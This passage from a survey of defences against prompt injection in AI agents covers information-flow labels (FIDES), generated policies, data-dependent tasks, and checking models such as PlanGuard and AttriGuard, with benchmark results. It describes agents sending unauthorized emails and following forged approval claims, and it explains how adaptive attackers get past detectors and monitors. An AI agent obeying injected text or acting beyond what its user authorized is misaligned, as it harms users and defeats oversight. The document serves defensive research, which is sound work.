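| The schedule from the quarantined model, stored as $VAR2 | Untrusted | User, John Doe |
| The call to send an email, and John Doe's address | Trusted | Everyone |

The planner had seen only the user's request and the names of variables when it chose the call and the address, so the email passes the integrity policy. The email also passes the confidentiality policy because its only recipient, John Doe, is on the list for $VAR2. The software therefore sends it.

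Now suppose the planner opens $VAR1, which makes the context untrusted, and the attacker's sentence causes it to search for password-reset emails. The search is allowed because it sends nothing out. It returns emails that only the user may read, and the planner then proposes sending them to the attacker's address. The integrity policy blocks the call because the context is untrusted, and the confidentiality policy would block it anyway because the attacker isn't a permitted reader. Neither check depends on recognizing the sentence as an attack. But the integrity policy would now also block the email to John Doe, which is a reason for the planner to leave $VAR1 closed.

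If the dentist appointment is private, only the user is on its reader list and on the list for any schedule that includes it, so the confidentiality policy blocks the email to John Doe that the user requested. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues avoided this by letting an email through if it passed either test. A request from the user then counts as permission to share the data, but an injected instruction doesn't, because it taints any context it enters. This is called robust declassification. However, an agent with a tainted context can still send John Doe anything he is already allowed to read, even if the user never asked for the message.

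### What the guarantee covers

The software blocks any call that the policy forbids, whatever the planner generates. This holds for new kinds of injection and for any model the agent uses, as long as the labels are correct, the policies are suitable and the tool descriptions can be trusted.

Labels can easily be wrong. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. They also mention that a system could relabel a document as trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it, but they warn against weakening the guarantee this way. The guarantee would then depend on the kind of detector that Nasr and colleagues defeated. FIDES would also trust a tool description written by a stranger, like those of the ride-hailing apps in Li and colleagues' tests.

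The policy also has to cover every route by which data can leave. FIDES normally treats the agent's answer to the user as harmless and checks only tool calls, but in EchoLeak the data left through an image in the answer. Costa and colleagues note that the software can check answers too where necessary. Microsoft proposes treating links to unapproved sites as public channels, so that these links could not contain private values.

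Even with correct labels and policies, an agent's choices can leak information, which is called an implicit flow. Suppose the agent reads a secret and uses it to choose which of two public documents to publish. The confidentiality policy allows either one, but anyone who sees the choice and knows how the agent made it learns one bit of the secret. Twenty such choices can distinguish 2^20 possibilities, just over a million, which is enough to reveal any six-digit code.

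Costa and colleagues describe the information that leaks this way as limited. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of information flow in agents, argues that these leaks can be made efficient in systems where data and control are interchangeable. Blocking the leaks entirely would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action after the agent has read anything confidential. Costa and colleagues consider that too restrictive and point out that web browsers accept the same compromise.

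Harmful values are probably a bigger practical problem. The attacker can still make the quarantined model write an empty schedule or recommend a particular hotel, because the policies allow untrusted text in a message. Payments are more worrying, because the FIDES experiments' policy for the tool that sends money checks whether the planner chose to make a payment in a trusted context, but ignores the labels of the amount and the account number. It would therefore allow a payment to a changed account number. Costa and colleagues' general version of the policy is stricter and also requires a trusted account number, but the agent then couldn't pay any bill whose details come from an untrusted document.

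### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 on AgentDojo, using one of the benchmark's strongest stock attacks. The attack succeeded 152 times against a basic agent, 21 times against FIDES without policy checks, and 20 times against the tool filter. Hiding data alone therefore greatly reduced the number of successful attacks, but the planner could still open a variable and follow the instructions inside.

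With the checks on, Costa and colleagues counted no successful attacks. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three, all in Slack tasks, which they reclassified after examining what had happened. In some cases like these, AgentDojo counts an attack as successful as soon as the agent requests a tool call, even if the software then blocks it. In others, the agent did something the policy allows, such as posting a message that everyone in the channel was already entitled to read. The reclassification seems fair for judging whether the policies held, but a user might still object to a message they never requested.

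Testing with a single fixed attack matters less here than it did for detectors and training, because better wording can't change a label. An adaptive attacker would look for a wrong label, a gap in the policy or a harmful value that the policy allows. The tests couldn't reveal wrong labels, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted whenever at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. Real developers don't know in advance which fields attackers will use. The tests also left out constrained decoding, so they don't show how well it works.

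Costa and colleagues report that, with policies enforced, FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16 percent more with OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before it answers. These are percentage points, averaged over the four sets of tasks. The full averages, calculated from their results without attacks, are:

| Agent | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 84% | 84% |
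| Basic, with policy checks | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 61% | 78% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 50% | 61% |

With the checks off, FIDES completed 6.3 percent fewer tasks than the basic agent with o1, and 23.7 percent fewer with GPT-4o. GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to consult the quarantined model when it should have, and o1 made these mistakes less often. The part of the gap caused by such mistakes will probably keep shrinking as models improve.

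The first and last rows are the more relevant comparison for someone deciding whether to protect an agent. With o1, adding FIDES with policy checks to an unprotected agent lowered the share of completed tasks from 84 to 61 percent. A better model can recover only some of this loss, because the policies block some tasks on purpose. Many of the banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which an integrity policy is meant to prevent.

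The basic agent did better than FIDES on the travel tasks, even with policies enforced. Most of those tasks need only tools that the policies allow in an untrusted context, so hiding the data gave the planner extra work without giving it any more tools it needed.

In one banking task, FIDES allowed an action that it should have blocked. The user had asked the agent to change the password if there was a suspicious transaction. The suspicious part was in an untrusted description that the planner couldn't read. The planner instead guessed that a large amount in a trusted field was suspicious, and changed the password. This violated no policy because the planner had read nothing untrusted.

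### Later tests and deployments

GPT-4o and o1 are now several generations old, and AgentDojo's attacks no longer distinguish good defences from bad ones. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), which enforces information-flow labels through a programming language, reports that every model it evaluated resisted all 105 AgentDojo attacks even with its policies off. It doesn't conclude that the policies are unnecessary, and notes that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences. A new test of FIDES would need stronger attacks, or would have to focus on how many legitimate tasks the agent can still complete.

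*Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026) makes a comparison of the latter kind, with poor results for FIDES. It applied a modified version to five applications, all of which completed every harmless task beforehand:

| Application | Harmless tasks completed with modified FIDES |
|---|---|
| Email responder | 0% |
| Candidate hiring | 0% |
| HR assistant | 38.5% |
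| Trip planner | 80% |
| Network monitor | 90% |

With the paper's own defence, which rewrites an application's prompts and code before release, the applications completed between 77 and 100 percent. Its researchers built three of the applications themselves and had an interest in the outcome, so this isn't an independent replication. The zeros are still plausible, because an email responder has to read strangers' emails and act on them, and strict policies forbid that unless the developer writes exceptions. It is unclear how much of the failure came from the policies and how much from FIDES itself.

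Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. The announcement describes an agent that sorts problem reports on GitHub. A malicious report contains hidden instructions to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a comment. The software labels the report untrusted. Even if the model follows the instructions and reads the file, the software blocks the comment because the file is labelled private and the comment tool accepts only public data. The software would also block an attempt to overwrite a file, because the context is untrusted.

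Microsoft also worked with GitHub to add labels to the official MCP tool that Willison used as an example of the lethal trifecta. Content from public repositories is labeled public and untrusted, while content from private ones is labeled private and trusted. An agent that has read both can no longer post publicly on its own. This shortcut is sensible, but the software would trust any outside text that someone had copied into a private repository. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, also has experimental support, but only for some of GitHub's tools. Microsoft has not published success rates for any of these versions.

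The May announcement said that if a developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats the tool's output as trusted and public, which would let an injection through. Microsoft's documentation now gives untrusted and public as the default. That protects against injections, but private data from an unlabelled tool still counts as public and could leak. *APPA* (2026), a later information-flow system, instead keeps a list of sources that nobody has labelled. Its design ensures that any call it allows with incomplete labels would still be allowed once the missing labels were filled in.

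### Policies written by hand

Someone has to set the rules for what each tool may do. In the FIDES experiments, three general policies covered 27 tools. Sending an email or a Slack message had to pass either the integrity or the confidentiality test. For 21 tools, including payments, deletions and password changes, the planner had to choose the call in a trusted context. Adding people to a calendar event had to pass both tests.

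Real policies can be more detailed, such as Microsoft's example for posting in a Teams channel, which is written in the policy language Rego. If the agent's context was trusted when it chose to post, the software allows the post. Otherwise, it looks up the channel's current members and allows the post if all of them may read the content. If some may not, it asks the user and lists who would gain access.

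A person can read and test a rule like this before anyone uses the agent, and the rule then applies to every request. But for each new set of tools connected through Microsoft's software, a developer has to specify each tool's output format, write a function that assigns the labels, and write or choose a policy. As a shortcut, Microsoft suggests using the descriptions that some tools already carry. For instance, a tool marked as read-only and confined to internal data could always run, while a tool marked as destructive might always need the user's review. The shortcut depends on the tools being marked correctly.

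A policy can also work without labels. A company can list the calls an agent may make and block everything else, which is called default-deny. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, call default-deny the most critical design pattern for securing agents, in guidance reported in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026). They recommend enforcing it with existing access-control software, such as Cedar or Open Policy Agent.

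### Policies generated for each task

A general policy can't anticipate that today's email should go only to John Doe, but a policy written for this one request can allow the agent to read today's calendar and email john.doe@company.com, and block everything else. That stops the theft of the password-reset emails without any labels. Writing rules by hand for every request is impractical, so researchers have language models write them.

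*Progent* (2025) defines a policy as a list of rules, each naming a tool and setting conditions on its arguments. Ordinary software checks every tool call against the list and blocks any that matches no rule. A language model writes the rules from the user's task and updates them at each step as new information arrives. For example, if the user asks the agent to send the schedule to the organizer of the afternoon meeting, the model can add the organizer's address to the rules once the agent has found it.

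That flexibility creates a weakness. The software enforces the rules reliably, but a model updates them based on what has happened so far, which may include text an attacker wrote. If that text leads the model to add an address to the list, the software will allow the email to that address.

*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) avoids this by having the model choose the policy once, from the user's request alone, and keeping it fixed whatever the tools return. The paper's system, CoDA, applies the policy while the model is generating a tool call rather than afterwards. It works with diffusion models, which produce text by refining a whole passage instead of adding one word at a time. Like a fixed plan, a fixed policy can't cover an address the agent discovers later unless it allows for such addresses in advance.

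The paper also tests CoDA with a policy written by hand for each AgentDojo task. The policy writers knew the request, the tools and exactly how the software would interpret each rule. These tests show how well enforcement works when the policy is good, separately from any mistakes the model makes in choosing a policy. The results are closer to a best case than to what users should expect, because a real agent receives requests that nobody has prepared for.

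A model can also help write permanent policies. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) translates an agent's prompt, its tool descriptions and a company's written policies into rules for Cedar. One model drafts the rules and another criticizes them. On a medical benchmark, these rules covered substantially more of the written policies than an earlier hand-coded set. However, a rule can cover a requirement and still get it wrong, and if a stranger wrote one of the tool descriptions, that text is part of the input used to write the rules.

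In *ActGov* (2026), a model proposes changes to the policy after analyzing the tools, the harmless tasks that the current rules blocked and the attacks that got through. A solver, a program that answers logical questions, then searches for any case in which the new rules would allow something that a fixed list of principles forbids. One principle is that untrusted content must never lead to an outgoing network action, whatever the task. The software adopts the new policy only if the solver proves that no such case exists.

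This seems the most sensible division of work so far, because the model can adjust the details while people decide what it may never permit. However, the proof covers only the principles somebody thought to write down. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which expresses its own policies as logical rules, cautions that such rules don't prove a policy is complete and recommends testing them on scenarios written by people who didn't write the rules.

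## Tasks in which the right action depends on untrusted content

Fixed plans and labels suit the schedule request because the user has already decided what should happen, and the calendar supplies only the wording of the email. For other requests, the right action depends on the content. If someone asks an assistant to do the tasks on a to-do list, the assistant can't know which tools it needs until it learns what is on the list, and other people may have added some of the items.

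### Data-independent and data-dependent tasks

Costa and colleagues give this difference an exact definition. They describe a task by the user's request, the available tools, and D, the set of all the states the data might be in when the agent starts. For each possible state d, let S(d) be the set of all sequences of tool calls, each ending in an answer to the user, that would complete the task. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence belongs to every one of these sets:

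⋂_{d ∈ D} S(d) ≠ ∅

If no single sequence works for all the possible data, the task is data-dependent.

The task "Send today's schedule to my boss John Doe" is data-independent. In the dual LLM design, the tool calls refer to the calendar's contents only by variable name, so the same calls work whatever the calendar contains.

Completing today's tasks in a to-do app, an example from Costa and colleagues, is data-dependent. One list might contain a dentist appointment to book and another a plumber to pay. The calls that book the appointment don't pay the plumber, so no single sequence of calls completes both lists.

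A planner that isn't allowed to read the list therefore has to fail on at least one of them. It receives the same request, tool descriptions and variable name in both cases, so it has no basis for choosing different calls. A better model doesn't help, because the planner lacks the necessary information. A quarantined model doesn't help either if its answer goes into another variable that the planner can't read. To handle both cases correctly, the planner needs some information about the list, which an attacker may have supplied.

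A planner that can't read untrusted content can sometimes guess, however. Costa and colleagues tested a planner that couldn't open variables or consult a quarantined model. It completed 43 percent of AgentDojo's travel tasks with GPT-4o and 2 percent with o1, although all of these tasks require some model to read untrusted text. The researchers found that GPT-4o's successes came partly from lenient scoring and partly from guesses, such as recommending the right hotel without seeing any ratings.

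Data independence doesn't make a task safe. Paying an invoice is data-independent, but the attacker may still have supplied the account number.

### How defences cope with open-ended requests

Costa and colleagues classify about a fifth of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as data-dependent, most of them in banking and Slack. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only 6 of the 97 as needing a plan that changes during the task. Their count is probably lower because a fixed plan with a branch, such as booking a hotel only if its rating is high enough, can handle many data-dependent tasks.

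They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require replanning. Each task also includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice on a checkout page that the customer must log in first. These are some of their results, with GPT-4o as the model except in the last row:

| Defence | Utility without attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| Protect AI's detector | 0% | 1% |
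| Tool filter | 8% | 4% |
| Program written in advance | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 7% | 2% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55% | 9% |

A detector that removes all instructions also removes the helpful ones, and a program written in advance has no step for an instruction that nobody foresaw. The scores of zero don't show how these defences would perform in everyday use, because every task in the benchmark requires what they rule out. The attack success rates are probably too low, since the researchers used a stock attack and admit that their attacks are weak against the newest models.

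Vague requests make attacks easier too. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) sorts AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. Some requests specify everything, some leave a detail such as the payee to a file, and some leave the action itself open, such as a request to carry out a to-do list. Against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, attacks succeeded 87.5 percent of the time when the action was open, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 percent for the other two kinds. Of the attacks adapted to the defended agent, the detector PIGuard let through 54 percent on open requests and 17 percent on fully specified ones. If the user asks the agent to do everything on a list, an attacker only has to add an item, which needn't look like an attack.

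Progent and two other systems that restrict the agent's actions kept the attack success rate at or below 11 percent for every kind of request. But on many open requests, Progent derives a policy that permits only read-only tools, which blocks legitimate payments, such as paying the plumber, along with payments to an attacker. Progent lowered overall utility by at most 7 percentage points, but the loss on open requests alone was probably larger.

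Ma and colleagues believe that people typically leave details to the agent. That seems likely, but neither benchmark measures what people ask for.

### Contextual integrity

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that better engineering can't remove this conflict entirely. In its example, an assistant receives an email that asks for a travel refund and claims that the department head has approved it. Asking for a refund isn't suspicious, so searching the email for hidden instructions doesn't help. The right action depends on whether the department head really approved the refund. An assistant that ignores everything in the email would also refuse refunds that the department head did approve.

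They analyse such cases with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that information isn't simply private or public. A laboratory may properly send a patient's test results to her doctor but not to her employer, because different settings have different norms. Each norm has five parameters. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply them to an agent's actions, and for the refund they might be:

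- **Sender:** the employee who makes the request.
- **Receiver:** the person whose bank account gets the money.
- **Subject:** the department whose budget pays for it.
- **Type of information:** a payment, as opposed to, say, a copy of the travel rules.
- **Authority:** the department head's approval. Nissenbaum's term for this parameter is the "transmission principle".

Changing one of these can make a proper action improper. For example, the assistant shouldn't pay the refund into a stranger's account even if the approval is genuine.

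On this view, familiar injections are false claims about one of the parameters. An attacker who imitates a system message gives a false sender, and one who cancels the user's instructions claims an authority they don't have. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect attackers to rely more on plausible claims, like the one about the department head's approval, as models learn to resist cruder ones.

### The impossibility argument

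The argument has four steps:

1. Whether an action is proper depends on the sender, receiver, subject, type of information and authority.
2. An attacker can supply a false value for any of these, chosen so that the action would be proper if the value were true.
3. An agent with no way to verify the claim can't distinguish a false value from a true one.
4. It must therefore treat both alike. If it accepts such claims, some attacks succeed, and if it rejects them, it refuses some legitimate requests.

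The attacker may not need to lie about the parameters. Suppose an email asks the assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. Confirming serves the user's interests if this is true, but an attacker could have made it up to get the assistant to confirm.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian call this argument informal, but they prove a narrower version in an appendix. Imagine one case in which the department head approved the refund and another in which an attacker invented the approval. Everything the agent can observe is identical in both, including the results of any checks. Let p be the probability that the agent pays, given what it observes. Because the observations are the same, p is the same in both cases. The agent wrongly pays the forged request with probability p and wrongly refuses the genuine one with probability 1 − p, and

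p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of the two errors therefore has a probability of 50 percent or more, however capable the model is. For example, an agent that pays 90 percent of the time refuses only 10 percent of genuine requests, but it pays 90 percent of forged ones.

### The experiments

To test current defences, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model write 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differ in one clause. In one pair, a colleague sends a contract for sign-off. In one version, the colleague claims that company rules have already authorized the recipient's assistant to send acknowledgments, while in the other, the colleague only mentions that an automated reply would be fine.

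Two detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59 at identifying the emails that claimed authority. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen email that claims authority above a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The experiment's design almost guarantees this result, because the emails contain none of the phrases that such detectors learn to recognize, and whether a reply is proper depends on the user's request, which the detectors weren't given. The experiment is good evidence that scanning emails alone can't catch this kind of deception, but it doesn't show that the detectors are bad at their usual task.

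The researchers also gave the emails to an assistant that could send replies. When the user had asked only for a summary, the assistant should never have sent anything. An assistant running Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0 percent of the emails that claimed authority. One running a version of the same model trained with SecAlign to resist injections replied to 88.2 percent.

False authority explains little of that rise, because replies to the neutral emails rose almost as much, from 49.8 to 85.1 percent. The training may have made the model more likely to use its tools, which would fit the results in *AgentDyn*, where Meta SecAlign completed 55 percent of tasks and the original Llama model 10 percent. Attacks in *AgentDyn* also succeeded slightly less often against Meta SecAlign (9 percent) than against the original model (12 percent). The finding is a warning about one model and one training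 method, and it doesn't establish that training against injections generally makes agents worse at judging what the user has authorized.

In another experiment, one model wrote deceptive emails, a second judged how the assistant responded, and the first used that feedback to revise the emails. The user had again asked only for a summary. The attack got the assistant, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to send an email in 96.7 percent of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67 percent for the unrevised emails. Most of the successful emails made it look as if the user, not the sender, had given permission. The best of them also worked on three other models without further revision, with success rates from 63.3 percent on GPT-5.4 to 92.6 percent on Gemini 3 Pro.

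Few real attackers would have such good conditions. The attacking model had the assistant's standing instructions and up to 45 tries per scenario. Those instructions also told the assistant to act without asking the user whether to send. Some of the deceptions would have been easy to check, since a mail program can search the user's sent folder for a message the user supposedly wrote.

Attacks that used only persuasion, without inventing permissions, rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They succeeded 79.0 percent of the time on GPT-5.2, but this figure is unreliable because the attacking model often broke the rule against inventing permissions.

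The remaining experiments involved no deception. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email contained two requests, one the user had authorized and one the user hadn't. For instance, a paralegal asks a lawyer's assistant to update the status of a case and also to tell an outside law firm that the lawyer accepts a contract clause. GPT-5.2 sent the unauthorized message in 65 percent of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 percent. In those cases, the models acted as if permission for one request covered the other. When the user added that outside messages needed their approval, the rates fell to 12 percent for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two.

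Earlier examples of what the user allowed also helped. In 300 scenarios, the user let the assistant handle certain requests from a colleague, who then asked for something else. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9 percent of these other requests without a history of permitted requests and 7.0 percent with one. GPT-5.4 improved less, from 36.2 to 24.5 percent.

These last two results concern a different problem from the impossibility argument, which is about cases where no information exists that could help the agent decide correctly. In both results the agents had such information, and clearer instructions or more examples reduced their mistakes.

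### What the argument assumes

The proof assumes that the genuine and forged requests look exactly alike to the agent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that this won't be true in every deployment, and that a reliable check removes the problem where one is available. They still expect the problem to persist because attackers can invent an unlimited variety of claims, while each check covers only some of them. This argument is plausible but is not part of the proof.

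The argument also applies to people. An accounts clerk who receives the refund email faces the same choice, and companies can still pay refunds because the clerk can look up the approval.

The paper's title is also stronger than its argument supports. An agent that rejects every claim it can't verify will never accept a forged approval, but it will turn away some honest employees. These two errors aren't always equally harmful. A genuine refund that arrives a day late is a nuisance, while money sent to a thief may never be recovered. A developer could therefore reasonably have the agent refuse unverified payment requests but accept unverified requests to confirm a meeting.

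### Confirming the claim elsewhere

The most direct solution is to get the missing evidence. Before paying, the software could look for the approval in the company's expense system, or ask the department head through an address it already has rather than one in the email. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) supports this approach. It describes indirect injection as a way around authorization and argues that filtering text without limiting the agent's authority treats only a symptom. If only the expense system can authorize a refund, the sentence in the email has no effect, however convincing it is.

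The check is only as reliable as the channel that grants authority. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) uses cryptographic keys, which the agent's tools can't read, to protect records of what the user has authorized, but its guarantee assumes that an attacker can't influence anything in the channels that grant authority. A department head's email account doesn't meet that condition if someone has broken into it, and neither does an approval from the department head's AI assistant if that assistant reads strangers' emails.

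The company also has to keep a record of approvals, connect it to the agent and accept some delay. Many claims, such as that a client is about to leave, can't be checked against any record.

### Accepting only narrow answers

Another approach, which FIDES supports, is to let the planner see only typed answers from the quarantined model. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes the same restriction and leaves the choice of types to the developer. For email, Costa and colleagues suggest a list of possible tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding a message.

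This makes some data-dependent tasks possible, but the developer has to foresee the choices. If a to-do item is to compare two plumbers' quotes and accept the cheaper one, the list may not include a matching action. A longer list covers more tasks but also gives an attacker more actions to choose from.

Restricting answers to a narrow type doesn't help with the refund, because the planner needs only a yes or no on whether the department head approved, and a false "yes" has the same type as a true one.

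### Asking the user

The agent can instead stop and ask the user. This often works well for a to-do list, because the user knows which items they wrote and can spot one they didn't. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attack experiment and *AgentDyn* both excluded this option by telling the agents not to ask. *AgentDyn* added that instruction because the agents kept stopping for confirmation and left tasks unfinished.

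That behaviour requires the user to be available, and an assistant that asks about every item saves little work. Costa and colleagues also warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) proposes measuring how much an agent relies on people, and presents Prudentia, a planner that takes the security policies into account when it chooses its steps. Prudentia completed more tasks with less human involvement than earlier systems that enforced the same policies but did not consider them when planning. It can avoid unnecessary questions, but it may have no way to avoid asking when the to-do list itself has to determine the action.

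The user may not know the answer either. An accounts clerk, for example, knows no more than the agent about whether the department head approved the refund, and only the department head can confirm it. A clerk who says yes because the email looks genuine makes the same mistake the agent would have made.

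## A second model that checks each action

When the right action depends on untrusted content, nobody can write the plan or the policy in advance. A developer can instead let the agent read that content and have a second model judge each action before the software runs it. Suppose a user asks for today's schedule, and an invitation on the calendar asks for password-reset emails. A content classifier, which judges the text the agent reads, may treat the invitation as ordinary office correspondence. The second model judges the agent's call to send those emails to a stranger, which looks wrong when the user asked only for a schedule.

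### Three choices and a trade-off

The developer of a checking model must make three choices. The first is what the model sees, from just the user's request and the proposed tool call to the agent's whole context. The second is what it compares the action with, such as the request itself, a list of expected actions, a set of written rules, or what the agent would have done in slightly different circumstances. The third is how it can respond, which may be to allow or block the action, send it back so that the agent tries something else, or ask a person.

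A checking model is also a language model, so untrusted text in its input can mislead it too. The developer can withhold that text, but the model may then lack the facts it needs. For example, a checking model that sees only the user's request to deal with the inbox and a proposed refund can't tell whether the refund is proper. If it also reads the email that claims a department head has approved the refund, it faces the same unverified claim as the agent.

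Three designs from 2026 handle this trade-off differently. One withholds retrieved text from the model that sets the standard, one rewrites the text first, and one shows the checking model the text but directs it to a few passages.

### PlanGuard: a list of expected actions

Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, compare the agent's actions with a list based on the user's request alone. For the schedule, their system works like this:

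1. A separate planner receives the request and the tool descriptions, and nothing else. It lists the calls it expects, in this case one to read the calendar and one to email John Doe.
2. The agent works in its usual loop and reads whatever the tools return. Software intercepts each call the agent proposes and looks for it on the list.
3. If the call matches an entry exactly, the software runs it. If the tool isn't on the list at all, the software blocks the call.
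4. If the tool is on the list but the arguments differ, a model decides whether the difference matters. It sees the request, the list, the proposed call and the agent's stated reasoning.

The last step is necessary because two models rarely phrase a call identically. One may write a date as "last_week" and the other as "lastweek". The planner also can't predict the text of the email to John Doe before the calendar has been read.

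Unlike plan-then-execute, PlanGuard lets the agent choose its next step after each result. However, the agent can use only tools the planner foresaw, so it still cannot complete a to-do list that requires an unexpected tool.

Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on the InjecAgent benchmark, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the model throughout. They told the agent to obey any command in a tool's output, so that the model's own resistance wouldn't hide the effect of the defence. Attacks succeeded 72.8 percent of the time without PlanGuard and never with it. Exact matching alone also stopped every attack, but it falsely flagged 27 percent of harmless cases in one part of the benchmark and 38 percent in the other. Adding the model in step 4 cut those rates to 0.97 and 3.28 percent, or 1.49 percent overall.

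The result of zero reveals little about whether step 4 would detect a changed recipient, because InjecAgent's attackers generally try to make the agent use a tool unrelated to the user's request, and the check on tool names blocks that. Gong and Deng acknowledge a related gap. If the user says "Pay the bill in the email", the planner can include a payment in the plan but can't determine the right account number. They also argue that attacks adapted to PlanGuard would be difficult, but they didn't test any.

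### AttriGuard: replaying each step

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, ask what caused a tool call. If the user's request caused it, the agent should still propose the call when the retrieved text has lost its power to give orders. They define the "control effect" of the retrieved text on a call c as

CE(c) = log P(c | H) − log P(c | H₀)

Here H is the agent's history up to that point, and H₀ is the same history with the facts left in but the steering influence of the retrieved text removed. A large value means that the retrieved text, rather than the user, is responsible for the call. Nobody can construct a perfect H₀, and commercial models don't usually reveal the probabilities, so AttriGuard approximates the comparison:

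1. The agent proposes a call, and the software holds it.
2. A model rewrites everything the tools have returned. It turns structured data such as JSON into plain sentences, and it turns orders into reports. "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent." At the strictest setting, it also weakens claims that an action is necessary.
3. The agent's model receives the same request and the same record of past actions, but with the rewritten results, and proposes its next call again.
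4. If the replay contains no call to the same tool, the software blocks the original. If it contains an identical call, the software runs the original. If only the arguments differ, another model decides whether the call still fits the user's request.
5. After a block, the agent receives an empty result with a warning and carries on with the task.

The rewriting keeps the meeting times, so the replay should still produce an email to John Doe. It reduces the attacker's sentence to a report that somebody wants some emails forwarded, which gives the agent much less reason to search the mailbox. AttriGuard keeps the user's request in the replay and looks for calls that disappear. MELON also runs the agent twice, but it removes the request and looks for calls that remain.

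Rewriting loses details, so an agent that always works from the rewritten text is less useful. With GPT-4.1 mini, utility was 62 percent when the agent worked that way and 71 percent when AttriGuard used the rewritten text only for checking.

He and colleagues tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo with four stock attacks, and then with an automated attacker modelled on that of Nasr and colleagues. The attacker had access to each defence's design and decisions, and had 200 tries at each of 61 cases. The table shows the results with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It includes PromptArmor, which uses a model to remove injected instructions from tool results.

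| Defence | Utility without attack | Attack success rate, stock attacks | Attack success rate, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 17% | not tested |
| PIGuard | 35% | 0.9% | 52% |
| PromptArmor | 54% | 0.5% | 30% |
| MELON | 54% | 0.3% | 82% |
| AttriGuard | 67% | 0% | 7% |

With Llama 3.3 70B, adaptive attacks succeeded 10 percent of the time against AttriGuard's strictest setting. Utility fell from 60 to 54 percent under a milder setting. Most of that loss came on travel tasks, which can need up to 18 tool calls. Each legitimate call has to pass its own replay, so a long task gives AttriGuard more chances to block one wrongly. AttriGuard also roughly tripled the time per task, from 11 to 32 seconds with Gemini.

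The adaptive result is impressive, but it comes from only 61 cases. Four successes in a sample that small are compatible with a true rate between about 2 and 16 percent. Giving the attacker 500 tries produced no further successes, while MELON's failure rate rose to 90 percent. All four successful attacks aimed to get the agent to visit a particular website. Visiting a site can pass for research on the user's behalf, so the planted text only had to mention it. The attack success rate in practice would therefore depend on how many harmful actions resemble a reasonable step in the user's task.

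He and colleagues also left out attacks that need no tool call and tasks in which the user hands the whole decision to outside text, such as the to-do list. This removed 4 of 96 tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases. They kept tasks that hand over only part of the decision. Suppose the user asks for an email to Alice if a web page is in English and to Bob if it isn't. The page may decide between Alice and Bob, but an email to Carol would require the page to influence the agent beyond that choice, which AttriGuard is designed to detect.

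### ActGuard: the tool and its arguments

An attacker who changes only an account number doesn't need an unexpected tool. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ActGuard*, therefore check the choice of tool and the origin of the arguments separately:

1. Each time the agent proposes a call, it also predicts one to three tools it will probably need next. The prediction doesn't restrict the agent. It only determines how the software checks the next call.
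2. If the next call uses a tool outside the prediction, the software splits earlier tool results into short passages and picks the five most relevant to the call. It then measures how strongly each one favoured the unexpected tool.
3. If the tool was expected, the software instead searches the earlier results for the passages most similar to the call's arguments, such as an address or an account number.
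4. A checking model reads the passages from step 2 or 3 with their neighbours, alongside the user's request, the proposed call and the earlier tool results. It decides which of the passages, if any, are injections.
5. If it finds none, the software runs the call. Otherwise the software deletes those passages from the context, and the agent proposes a new call, which goes through the same check. The software allows two such repairs per action.

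The measurement in step 2 compares the proposed tool f with g, the likeliest of the predicted tools. For a passage s, the score is

Δ(s) = [log P(f) − log P(f without s)] − [log P(g) − log P(g without s)]

with each logarithm divided by the length of the tool's name. A positive score means that the passage made f more attractive relative to g, and the software sends it to the checking model. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, supplies the probabilities in place of the agent's own model.

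The predictions cover only the next step because longer ones fail. One-step predictions matched the agent's behaviour 54 to 72 percent of the time, depending on the model and whether there was an attack. Predictions of the complete plan matched at most 16 percent of the time without an attack and never with one.

Wang and colleagues used *AgentDyn*, the benchmark in which every task requires replanning:

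| Agent's model | Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | None | 46.7% | 35.4% | 51.1% |
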